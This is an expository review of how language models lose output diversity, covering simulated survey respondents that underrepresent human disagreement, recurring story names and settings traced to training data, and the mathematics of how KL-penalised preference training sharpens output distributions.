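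Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that simulated survey answers varied much less than real ones among people with the same profile. When they ran the same regressions on simulated and real data, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) found that GPT-3.5 gave practically the same response every time to several nuanced questions, an effect they called the "correct answer" effect. In *Are Large Language Models Chameleons?* (2024), the answers GPT-3.5 simulated for women on one European survey question had nearly the same average as real women's answers, but almost no variance.

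A constructed example shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 real people and 100 simulated people rate their local buses from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 40 | 90 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 |
| **Mean** | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| **Variance** | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| **Collision probability** | 0.26 | 0.82 |

The averages match exactly, but the simulation shows almost none of the real respondents' disagreement and includes nobody who is very unhappy with the buses. Researchers therefore need to compare variances, differences between groups and correlations between questions as well as means, since a simulation can match the real data on any one of these and not on the others.

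### Averages and variance

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) matched each simulated respondent to a real one. They took 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and described each person by 31 traits, including country, age, income and 21 personal values. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as each person.

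The simulated averages were off by about half a human standard deviation on a typical question. Life satisfaction matched closely, but both models greatly exaggerated interest in politics. "Quite interested" made up 80% of Gemini's answers and 89% of GPT-5-mini's, compared with 33% of real people's. Only about one in a thousand simulated respondents was not at all interested, against one in five real people.

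Tests that use familiar questions may overstate how closely simulated respondents match real ones. Tigre and Souto cite a 2025 test by Morris and colleagues in which a simulation came within about 4 percentage points on a frequently polled question but missed by 10 to 18 points on new questions about immigration.

Across the 15 European questions, the variance of the simulated answers averaged 87% of the human figure for Gemini and 62% for GPT-5-mini. However, Gemini's answers varied more than people's on six questions, including one that asked, on a scale from 0 to 10, whether most people can be trusted. On that question, the most common number made up 43% of Gemini's answers and only 19% of people's. Gemini's answers could have a higher variance and still be concentrated on one number because variance depends on how far apart the answers are, while collision probability depends only on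 how often they match.

The loss of variance can also be much worse for some countries than for others. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), simulated Nigerians kept only 11% of the human spread, compared with 70% to 87% for simulated respondents from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. Raising the temperature up to 1.0 did not bring two models' answers closer to the human ones.

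### People with the same traits disagree

The variance of a set of answers has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big],$$

where $Y$ is the answer and $X$ is the person's traits. The first part comes from differences between the average answers of people with different traits. The second comes from disagreement among people with the same traits.

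Suppose half the bus passengers live in a city, where the average rating is 2.8, and half live in the countryside, where it is 3.2. Differences between the two groups account for only 0.04 of the total variance of 1.2, or about 3%. Now suppose every simulated city resident answers 2 and every simulated country resident answers 4. The mean is still 3.0 and the variance is 1.0, close to the real figure, but place of residence determines every answer.

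Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination: the persona determines the simulated answer far more strongly than the same traits determine a real person's. They used regressions to predict each answer from the 31 traits and expressed the results as shares of the human variance:

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance predicted by the traits | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
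| Remaining variance | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

Most human variation was therefore disagreement that the traits could not predict, and the simulations lacked most of it. Gemini's answers correlated more strongly with the typical answer for a profile (0.59) than real people's own answers did (0.44). Gemini's answers correlated at only 0.28 with those of the actual person.

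Some of the remaining variance in human answers is error from people misreading questions or answering carelessly, which a good simulation need not copy. But error cannot explain the whole gap. Even if it made up half of the total human variance, the traits would predict about 38% of the rest (0.192/0.5), compared with 70% of the variance in Gemini's answers and 73% in GPT-5-mini's.

Asking the model again does not restore the missing disagreement either. When GPT-5-mini answered three times for each of 1,000 personas, the variation between its repeated answers was only 12% of the unpredicted human variance. Suchecki and Florès could not usefully run this test on Gemini because they had set its temperature to 0.

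The models also relied heavily on traits that resembled the question. When the question was about personal responsibility for climate change, caring about nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers but only 25% of that in people's answers, for which country mattered more. The prompt always listed the values just before the question, which may have increased their influence. Removing the three most influential traits halved the predictable variation, but the model then relied more on a few of the others.

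Li, Li and Qiu (2025) suggest that the simulated answers in their study may be similar because the model gives the most likely answer for each persona. Suppose 60% of people with a certain profile would answer yes. A model that always answers yes is correct for 60% of them but shows none of their disagreement. A model that answers yes at random 60% of the time reproduces the disagreement but is correct for only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²).

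### Exaggerated differences between groups

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) warned that models flatten identity groups, replacing the variety within each group with a stereotype. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, describe their finding as the opposite, because the models exaggerated differences between groups. The findings are compatible. If simulated conservatives all give one answer and simulated liberals all give another, each group is too uniform and the gap between them is too large.

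Chen and colleagues tested two Claude models and two Llama models on ten questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. They calculated the share of variance explained by group membership. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variance in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulations. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10% for real respondents and 60% to 69% for simulated ones.

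The smaller differences that Chen and colleagues report are less convincing, because they simulated only about 100 people per question but calculated the human figures from the full surveys. In a sample of 100 people divided into seven political categories, group membership explains about 6% of the variance on average even when politics has no effect. The median excess in the US data was 3 to 10 percentage points, so chance could explain much of it, though not a rise from 1.5% to 67%. The European study avoids this problem by comparing equal numbers of real and simulated people.

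These exaggerations could mislead a company or campaign choosing whom to target. Claude Sonnet 4.6's simulated respondents gave the wrong answer about which group held an attitude most strongly in 50% of the US comparisons and 72% of the international ones. Some of these errors came from chance variation in the small samples.

The Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) reports similar exaggeration, along with some answers that looked nearly universal. Pew tested "digital twins", simulations based on profiles of real people. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), from the same project, adds that the results were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

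Models sometimes match or understate real group differences. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) changed one trait at a time in personas based on Lithuanian employees. Changing whether the persona was a manager moved the answers by 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. Changing education moved them by 0.33, less than the real difference of 0.44.

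### Correlations between questions

Researchers often care less about single answers than about how answers correlate, such as whether people who trust others are also more open to immigration. If a few traits determine all of a persona's answers, these correlations become too simple. In Suchecki and Florès's data, the participation ratio over the 15 questions was 9.7 for people and just over 5 for both models, so the simulated answers varied in far fewer directions. The models answered each question in a separate conversation, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

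*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) examined the same problem in 28 models, using 52 attitude questions from the General Social Survey. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models with seven surveys on subjects such as health, marriage and income. Four of the surveys followed people over time. The tests covered single variables, relationships between variables, and the order of events in people's lives. When the prompts gave few details about a person, the models tended to reduce real variety to simplified types.

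Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė checked whether a psychologist could analyse simulated answers as if they were real. Their human data came from 263 Lithuanian employees' answers to 68 questions about organisational change, engagement and performance at work. They scored 37 models on six properties, including the distribution of answers, the correlations between them and the differences between groups. The best model scored 0.81 out of 1. A Gaussian copula scored 0.82 without a language model. This conventional statistical method generates random respondents from the distributions and correlations in a human sample. The real answers of the 100 people being simulated scored 0.89.

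The simulated data also showed indirect effects that the human data did not. In an indirect effect, one factor influences another through a third, as when attitudes to change affect performance by way of engagement. Of the seven paths with no significant effect in the human data, four had one in the simulated data. A sample of 263 people can miss weak effects, so some of these might be real. A stronger sign of a problem is that regressions fitted to simulated people predicted real people's answers worse than guessing the average would, while regressions fitted to real people explained 28% of the variance.

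### Where simulations do track human answers

Chen and colleagues compared their models with a lookup table, which predicts that a person will give the most common answer among real people with the same traits. On the US questions, the table was right 59% of the time, and no model did better. On the international questions, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 17% to 25% for models asked for a single answer. But a lookup table requires human answers to the same question, and the main attraction of simulation is that it can be used on questions nobody has asked yet.

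For *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) built 1,271 personas from people who had taken a 2025 survey in the Baltimore area. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each person's traits and answers to 258 questions. They registered the model's predictions for 22 new questions before the 2026 survey began, so the model could not have memorised the results.

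GPT-4.1 ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71 between the predicted and actual rankings. Two statistical methods that used only the 2025 answers reached about 0.2. The model was even better at predicting which questions would divide city and county residents, with a correlation of 0.88, as high as the agreement between two random halves of the human sample.

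The simulation was much worse at predicting how much people would disagree. The correlation between simulated and human variance was 0.31, compared with 0.92 between the two halves of the human sample. The average variance was 0.06 for simulated answers and 0.10 for human ones. Every simulated person said they never cycled. A researcher could therefore use the simulation to find questions likely to draw very high or very low answers, but not to judge whether a question will draw a range of views.

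More detailed personas can help. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, personas that included earlier survey answers produced more varied responses than those with only demographic traits. Only the personas with survey answers reproduced an effect that depended on three factors at once. Adding detail does not fully solve the problem, however, since the European personas already included 21 personal values.

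Researchers can also ask the model for the whole distribution of answers instead of a single answer. Chen and colleagues measured the error as Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. On the US questions, the error was 0.06 to 0.09 with single answers and 0.01 to 0.02 with distributions. However, the smallest Llama model often failed to return a usable distribution. Accurate totals for a population also do not show which people hold which views.

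In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) think the remaining problems are solvable and recommend more detailed prompts and training on social science data. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) accepts such fixes for exploratory work but notes that they lack the statistical guarantees researchers need to confirm a hypothesis.

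### Correcting a simulation with human answers

Prediction-powered inference uses a small human sample to estimate the simulation's error and then subtracts it. If $\bar f$ is the average of a large simulated sample, and $n$ people have both a real answer $y_i$ and a simulated answer $f_i$, the corrected average is

$$\hat\theta = \bar f + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i).$$

Suppose 60% of 10,000 simulated people support a policy. Among 200 people who also answered the real survey, the model predicted 58% support, but the actual figure was 48%. Subtracting this 10-point error from 60% gives a corrected estimate of 50%.

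The correction removes the bias if the 200 people are a random sample of the population. Whether it is more precise than their answers alone depends on how well the simulation tracks individuals. In the European study, GPT-5-mini's answers had 0.615 times the human variance and a correlation of 0.26 with the matched people's answers. With those figures, the variance of $y_i - f_i$ is

$$1 + 0.615 - 2(0.26)\sqrt{0.615} \approx 1.21,$$

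which is 21% higher than the variance of the human answers. The researcher would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the simulation. Newer versions of the method give the simulated answers less weight when they are poor predictors. The best possible weight would reduce the variance to 1 − 0.26², or about 0.93, making 200 human answers worth about 215. Over-determination thus limits the value of a simulation even after its bias is gone.

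*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) studies how best to combine simulation with correction. A correction that works for a whole population can make the results worse for a group within it. Tigre and Souto report that one of their population-wide corrections reduced bias for non-Hispanic White people by 45% but increased it for women by 59%.

Tigre and Souto propose that researchers decide whether to trust, correct or abandon each simulation. They distinguish errors in who is simulated from errors in the answers the model generates for them. If a simulated panel contains too many young city dwellers, a company can give them less weight. If the model also overstates how much they want a product, reweighting will not fix that, and the company needs answers from real young city dwellers.

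Under this scheme, researchers need human evidence on the particular question before they can trust a simulated panel. To correct one, they need a complete list of the people invited to the survey, a record of who replied, and their answers. The people who did not reply must also resemble those with the same known traits who did. In simulations where this last condition failed because whether people replied depended on their answer, the 95% confidence intervals almost never contained the true value. Tigre and Souto recommend abandoning the simulated panel when such conditions do not hold.

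Even a very small human survey may be better than a simulated one. *Synthetic social data* (Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo, 2025) compared six models with World Values Survey results from Argentina, China, the UK and the US. In 61% of cases, the average answer of two randomly chosen respondents was closer to the full survey's average than the simulated average was. With 16 respondents, this rose to more than 86%. Sixteen people are still too few to measure differences between groups, and a researcher who recruits volunteers will not get a random sample.

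## Recurring names, jokes and settings, and where they come from

Some of a model's defaults are easy to recognise, such as a lighthouse keeper named Elias or a pun about a scarecrow. They can arise in at least three ways, and a search of the training data helps to tell them apart:

| Origin | Example | What a search of the training data finds |
|---|---|---|
| Copied passage | A software licence, word for word | The same long run of words in at least one document |
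| Stock item | A well-known pun | The item in many separate documents |
| Amplified default | A lighthouse keeper named Elias | The item in few documents, at a far lower rate than in the output |

These categories can overlap. A pun may be a stock joke and still appear more often in a model's replies than in any collection of jokes.

### Copied passages

In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) measured copying in three base models whose developers have released all the training data, including OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI. They looked for matches of at least 50 tokens, because even sentences that were not in the data shared runs of about seven tokens with it on average, and as many as 49.

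When the prompt was an everyday sentence, 0.4% to 0.9% of continuations contained a long match with training text. The share was 9% to 14% when the prompt was the opening of a training document. With no prompt, OLMo 3 produced a long match 41% of the time, mostly computer code and coding exercises. Copying is therefore probably not the source of the names in ordinary stories. However, the study did not cover post-trained assistants, and its search could not detect paraphrases.

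### ChatGPT's 25 jokes

For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023), Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times in early 2023, using ten wordings and a new conversation each time. Twenty-five jokes accounted for over 90% of the 1,008 they received. The most common, about a scarecrow who won an award for being outstanding in his field, came up 140 times. Together with jokes about a blushing tomato, a sad maths book and untrustworthy atoms, it made up half the total.

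An ordinary web search found all 25 jokes in the same wording, which suggests that they were stock jokes. Their counts were less even than they would have been if ChatGPT had drawn at random from a fixed list, a possibility Jentzsch and Kersting had considered. Some of the rarer replies mixed up existing jokes. In one, a man puts his money in a blender because he wants to make time fly, a punchline that belongs to a joke about a watch.

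A web search can't show how often each joke appeared in ChatGPT's training data. The scarecrow joke may have been the most common one there, or training may have amplified it.

### Elias and the lighthouse

*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) provided early evidence of recurring story elements by analysing 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models. The prompts varied the type of story, the audience, and the supposed author's gender, ethnicity, education and sexual orientation. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the newest model, repeatedly used names such as Amara, Rachel and Mary, whoever the author was supposed to be. Hamilton suspected that excessive post-training was the cause. However, text-davinci-003 had also gone through RLHF and its stories were less repetitive, so RLHF alone does not explain the difference.

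In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) tried to trace such defaults to their source. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model five plain prompts, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story". Each model answered each prompt 1,000 times, producing 20,000 stories in all.

Another language model extracted the characters' first names, the settings and the occupations. Hamilton and Mimno selected a core of 11 words that covered most of the stories, choosing from those that at least two of the four models used. At least one of the 11 appeared in 88.3% of stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1%, "Elias" in 26.5%, "Mara" in 16.7% and "Elara" in 13.1%. The other six were occupations: clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The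 Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

The models overlapped much more in their use of lighthouses than in their choice of names. "Elias" appeared mainly in Gemini's stories, at 10,752 occurrences per million words, compared with 9 in Claude's. GPT-5.4-Mini favoured "Mara" and OLMo favoured "Elara". A researcher who combined stories from the four models would get a better mix of names, but many of the stories would still include lighthouses.

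Hamilton and Mimno then looked for the words in possible sources:

1. They began with 2,700 English-language novels published between 2007 and 2021. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in the novels.
2. They searched the web text used to train OLMo 3, and trained a classifier to pick out the fiction. The core words were still rare.
3. They searched OLMo 3's post-training data, which contained 78,958 stories. Only 3,053 of these, or 3.8%, included any of the 11 words.

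Because only OLMo's training data was available, the most direct comparison is with OLMo's own stories. The table gives occurrences per million words for five of the core words:

| Word | Novels | Web fiction | Post-training stories | OLMo's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
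| conductor | 5.0 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 0.9 |

"Lighthouse" was about 190 times as frequent in OLMo's output as in its post-training stories, and "Elara" about 60 times. "Mara" was only four times as frequent, and "conductor" was less frequent in the output than in those stories. These words were chosen because the four models as a group used them often, but OLMo amplified them very unevenly.

That choice exaggerates the contrast somewhat, since words selected for being common in one collection will usually be rarer in others, but it can't account for a gap this large. On a Reddit forum where people write stories from prompts, "lighthouse" appeared in 0.09% of 272,600 stories. However, those writers were answering many different prompts, and nobody has collected human replies to the bare prompt "Write a story".

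### Why a rare story might become the default

Many of the other post-training stories were fan fiction about copyrighted characters, crude comedy or adult material. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training teaches models to avoid such content, which leaves inoffensive stories like the one about the lighthouse. They did not test this idea, and it does not explain why the models converged on a lighthouse rather than an equally inoffensive setting, such as a bakery or a railway station.

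A simpler possibility is that the lighthouse stories were replies to vague requests. A request for fan fiction about a particular cartoon is unlikely to produce a character named Elias. If lighthouses were common in the replies to "Write a story", OLMo could have learned to answer that prompt with a lighthouse story even though such stories were rare overall. The published counts do not separate vague requests from specific ones.

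The core words were more common in the stories for later stages of post-training, appearing in 3.0% of those for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% for preference training and 10.9% for reinforcement learning. But Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each preference pair, whereas preference training depends on how the preferred answer differs from the rejected one. If the rejected answers mentioned lighthouses just as often, training on the pairs would do little to make the model mention them more.

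Other models generated some of that preference data. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), OLMo 3's developers made 125,000 pairs by taking the preferred answer from a large Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a much smaller Qwen3 model. If a lighthouse appears in those answers, it could be a Qwen default that came from Qwen's training data.

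The study therefore found where the words appear, but it did not show that those 3,053 stories caused the default. A direct test would remove the stories, repeat the training and count again how often lighthouses appear. Comparing models before and after each training stage can at least show at which stage a default becomes stronger.

### What happens when a researcher bans the names

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested the obvious remedy for a model that overuses the name "Elias", which is to forbid it. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, they had 20 models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German under various conditions. In the main tests, each prompt supplied five pictures or words to include in the story.

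When models were given no special instructions, two characters from the same model had a 7.3% chance of sharing a name, the same chance as if the model chose equally among about 14 names. Real-world popularity does not explain this repetition. "Leo" was the most common name in both the French stories and the French birth register, but it accounted for 16.6% of the characters and only 0.7% of births.

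The researchers then gave each model a list of its 20 most common names and told it not to use them. The chance that two characters shared one of a model's usual names fell from 7.0% to 0.2%, but the chance that they shared some other name rose from about 0.3% to 1.4%. Gemma, for example, began to use "Hemlock" repeatedly. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this a balloon effect and write that the new names concentrate "just as heavily", but on average only about a sixth of the lost concentration reappeared in new names. Llama 3.3 was an exception because its overall concentration rose. It rarely named characters at first, but after the ban it used "Zorvath" 78 times and "Zephyrine" 73 times.

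The ban also made the names less realistic. The share that appeared in official name registers fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names produced no improvement.

The most effective method was to choose the names last. The model wrote the story with placeholders and proposed five sets of names, and a program chose one set, rejecting names that had already appeared too often. This reduced the chance of a shared name to 0.4% and kept the names much more realistic than the ban did. The method does not change the plot, and it may overcorrect, since the researchers acknowledge that it reuses names less than human fiction does.

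### Repeated plots

Plots are harder to count because the same event can appear in different words. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the beginning of a very short story by Franz Kafka in which a man asks a policeman the way to the station. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled this. The policeman told the man to take the second left in 50 continuations and the second right in 18, and 16 mentioned a bakery. GPT-4 may well have seen Kafka's ending, since the text is freely available online, but it wrote more conventional ones.

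To measure such repetition, Xu and colleagues divided stories into short segments and cut each story off at various points. A model wrote 20 new continuations from each cut, and GPT-4 judged whether the events of a later segment recurred in them. If $p_{i,j}$ is the share of continuations from cut $j$ that repeat segment $i$, the segment's uniqueness score is

$$\mathrm{SG}_i = \frac{-\sum_{j<i} 0.9^{\,j} \ln p_{i,j}}{\sum_{j<i} 0.9^{\,j}} .$$

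Earlier cuts get more weight, because an event is more predictable if a model reaches it from less of the story. A segment that recurs in one of 20 continuations from every cut scores 3.0. One that never recurs scores 13.8, apparently because the calculation replaces zero with one in a million. Twenty continuations can't show that an event is that rare, so the score is better for ranking segments than for measuring how much more unusual one is than another.

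Human plots scored much higher than those by GPT-4 and Llama 3 on 50 story prompts from Reddit and 50 summaries of television episodes. But this comparison favours people because models wrote all the continuations. Human writers could repeat one another constantly and still score well if models rarely had the same ideas. A fair test would need 20 people to continue each story.

The evidence that models resemble each other is stronger. When GPT-4 wrote the continuations for Llama 3's stories, Llama's scores rose by only 0.6 to 1.6 points, compared with a gap of more than 6 points between Llama and people. GPT-4 therefore produced Llama's plot events almost as often as Llama did.

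### Galaxy, quasar, xylophone

Models tend to repeat the same words even when explicitly asked for variety. The Divergent Association Task, a test of creativity, involves listing ten words that are as different in meaning as possible. *CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) gave the test repeatedly to six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On average, a model's ten most common words made up 25.5% of all the words it gave. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most common words in all three model families tested.

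The test scores the distance between the words within one list, so a model could give the same list every time and still score high. The study does not report how often people repeat each other's words on this task or trace the recurring words to training data. These words could be stock examples of unrelated words or amplified defaults.

### Searching an open training corpus

A researcher who suspects a default in a fully open model can investigate it as follows:

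1. Sample the model repeatedly and measure how often the item appears.
2. For a phrase or passage, search for exact matches. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that finds the longest stretches of a reply that occur word for word in the training data. It keeps the stretches made up of the least common words and retrieves up to ten documents for each.
3. For a name or setting, count its occurrences per million words in each training stage, and count stories separately from other text.
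4. Compare those rates with the output of the same model, as the table for OLMo does.
5. Read a sample of the matches to find out what prompts they answered, whether they are duplicates, and whether another model wrote them.

The search tool is fast because its index sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so the longest match for any phrase is next to where that phrase would be filed. On 4.6 trillion tokens of OLMo data, a search for a whole reply took about 4.5 seconds. The tool would find "take the second left" but not a paraphrase, so searching for a plot needs a classifier or a human reader. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the output.

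### Closed models

Outsiders can count the recurring names, jokes and settings in stories by Claude, Gemini or GPT, but cannot trace their origins because the developers do not publish their training data. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that all current models were probably trained on similar preference data, but their only evidence for the closed models is that the stories are alike. The models could also have learned from one another's output, or from raters with similar tastes. Outsiders cannot distinguish these explanations by collecting more stories.

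OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that began after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. OpenAI found that the word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies since that model's launch. A "Nerdy" personality setting later accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". OpenAI compared outputs for the same training tasks and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage this personality gave higher scores to outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to outputs without them.

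During training, the words also became more common in replies without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI then found many examples of them in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It describes a feedback loop in which developers reward a habit and then train on outputs that contain it. GPT-5.5 used the words more than its predecessor did, although it never had the Nerdy setting. Only OpenAI could examine the rewards, although users could have counted mentions of goblins in the replies.

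## What training does to the range of answers

OpenAI traced ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to a reward that favoured them. For standard reinforcement learning, a short formula gives how much a reward of any size changes the range of answers. It explains how a small preference for one answer can make that answer the dominant default.

### Reward and the starting model

A model that developers train for reward alone can drift towards text that scores well but reads badly. They therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximise

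$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained model's output distribution for a prompt, $\pi_0$ is the starting model's, and $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions is $\sum_y \pi(y)\ln[\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)]$, which is zero if they match and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$.

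The best possible distribution is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective, which becomes $\beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training that needs no separate reward model, aims at a distribution of the same form.

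Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting model compares time to a river with probability 0.5, to a thief with probability 0.3 and to a weaver with probability 0.2. If all three metaphors receive the same reward, ideal training leaves these probabilities unchanged. If the river's reward is 0.1 higher than the others' and $\beta$ is 0.05, its odds relative to each of them rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. The probabilities become about 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05.

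Without the penalty, the best model would answer with a river every time, however small the river's advantage. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* criticises the unpenalised objective for leading to this result, which it calls distribution collapse.

### Raters who prefer typical text

Where would a small advantage for rivers come from? Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that the people who rate answers favour familiar text even when it is no better, a tendency they call typicality bias. They cite psychological research in which people came to like things they had met before and judged easily read text to be more truthful. Their model of the reward is

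$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_0(y),$$

plus a noise term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and so has no effect on the result. The starting model's log-probability stands in for typicality, since a base model gives higher probabilities to text that resembles what it has read. The number $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias.

Putting this reward into the formula for the best distribution turns the bias into a power, because $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\ln\pi_0(y)}$ is $\pi_0(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$:

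$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

Any positive $\alpha$ makes the power greater than 1, which sharpens the starting distribution. If the three metaphors are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and the power alone decides. With $\alpha$ four times as large as $\beta$, the power is 5:

| Metaphor | Starting probability | Fifth power | Rescaled to add up to 1 |
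|---|---|---|---|
| River | 0.5 | 0.03125 | 0.92 |
| Thief | 0.3 | 0.00243 | 0.07 |
| Weaver | 0.2 | 0.00032 | 0.01 |

The collision probability rises from 0.38 to 0.85, and the effective number of metaphors falls from 2.6 to 1.2. The raters in this example only lean towards the more familiar metaphor, and do not think that a river is a better metaphor than a thief. Training turns that leaning into a near-certainty that the model will choose the familiar one.

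Raising the probabilities of answers to the fifth power is the same as sampling whole answers at a temperature of 0.2. A user can't undo this by setting the temperature to 5, because temperature applies to one token at a time and would also bring the probabilities of sensible and nonsensical text closer together.

*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The paper compares 6,874 pairs of responses that answer the same prompt and have equal correctness scores. Within these pairs, raters tended to give the higher helpfulness score to the response that was more probable under a base model. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

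This is good evidence that ratings rise with typicality, but when two answers are equally correct, the more typical one may also be clearer or better organised, which would give raters a sound reason to prefer it. The estimates also don't give the power for a real assistant. The derivation uses the log-probability of a whole answer, whereas the test used an average per token, so 0.57 cannot directly replace $\alpha$ in the formula. The paper's remedy is a prompt that asks for several answers with their probabilities, but its success would not show how much of the narrowing came from raters.

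### Why the penalty does not preserve variety

The penalty keeps the trained model close to the starting one, but this does not guarantee varied answers in practice. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero, because $e^{r/\beta}$ is never zero, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but a probability above zero can still be far too small for anyone to see the answer.

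GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, calculate how a small difference in reward changes the odds between two answers. With a KL penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer by $e^{100}$, or more than $10^{43}$. If the two answers began equally likely, the one with the lower reward would effectively disappear.

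Equal rewards cause a different problem. In training on mathematics, developers usually give every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong one 0. The ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers then stays the same whatever the penalty strength $\beta$, so a correct solution that began 100 times less likely than another stays 100 times less likely. GX-Chen and colleagues also examined a version of the penalty with the two distributions swapped, which many researchers expect to protect variety, and found that it could fail in the same ways.

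They tested this by training a small Qwen model to answer with a random 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the trained model gave only one answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. Under the formula, the ideal result keeps the starting ratio, which explains why training did not correct the imbalance but not why the other number disappeared. Chance during training probably caused that, because a model that happens to produce more 1s earns more of its rewards for 1s.

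GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to subtract $\beta\ln\pi_0(y)$ from the reward for answers above a quality threshold, so that rarer good answers get a higher reward. This reverses typicality bias by setting $\alpha$ to $-\beta$, so the power $1+\alpha/\beta$ is zero and all good answers become equally likely. Many runs with this reward produced 1s and 2s in nearly equal numbers.

The benefit was less clear for a model trained on real chat prompts. The model gave an average of 4.0 distinct answers before training, 3.9 to 4.0 after training by two ordinary methods, and 4.1 to 4.6 after training with the changed reward, with standard errors of about 0.25. The spread of the embeddings fell by similar amounts with every method. Making two known answers equally likely is much easier than doing the same for all the good replies to an open question, most of which the model never produces during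 training.

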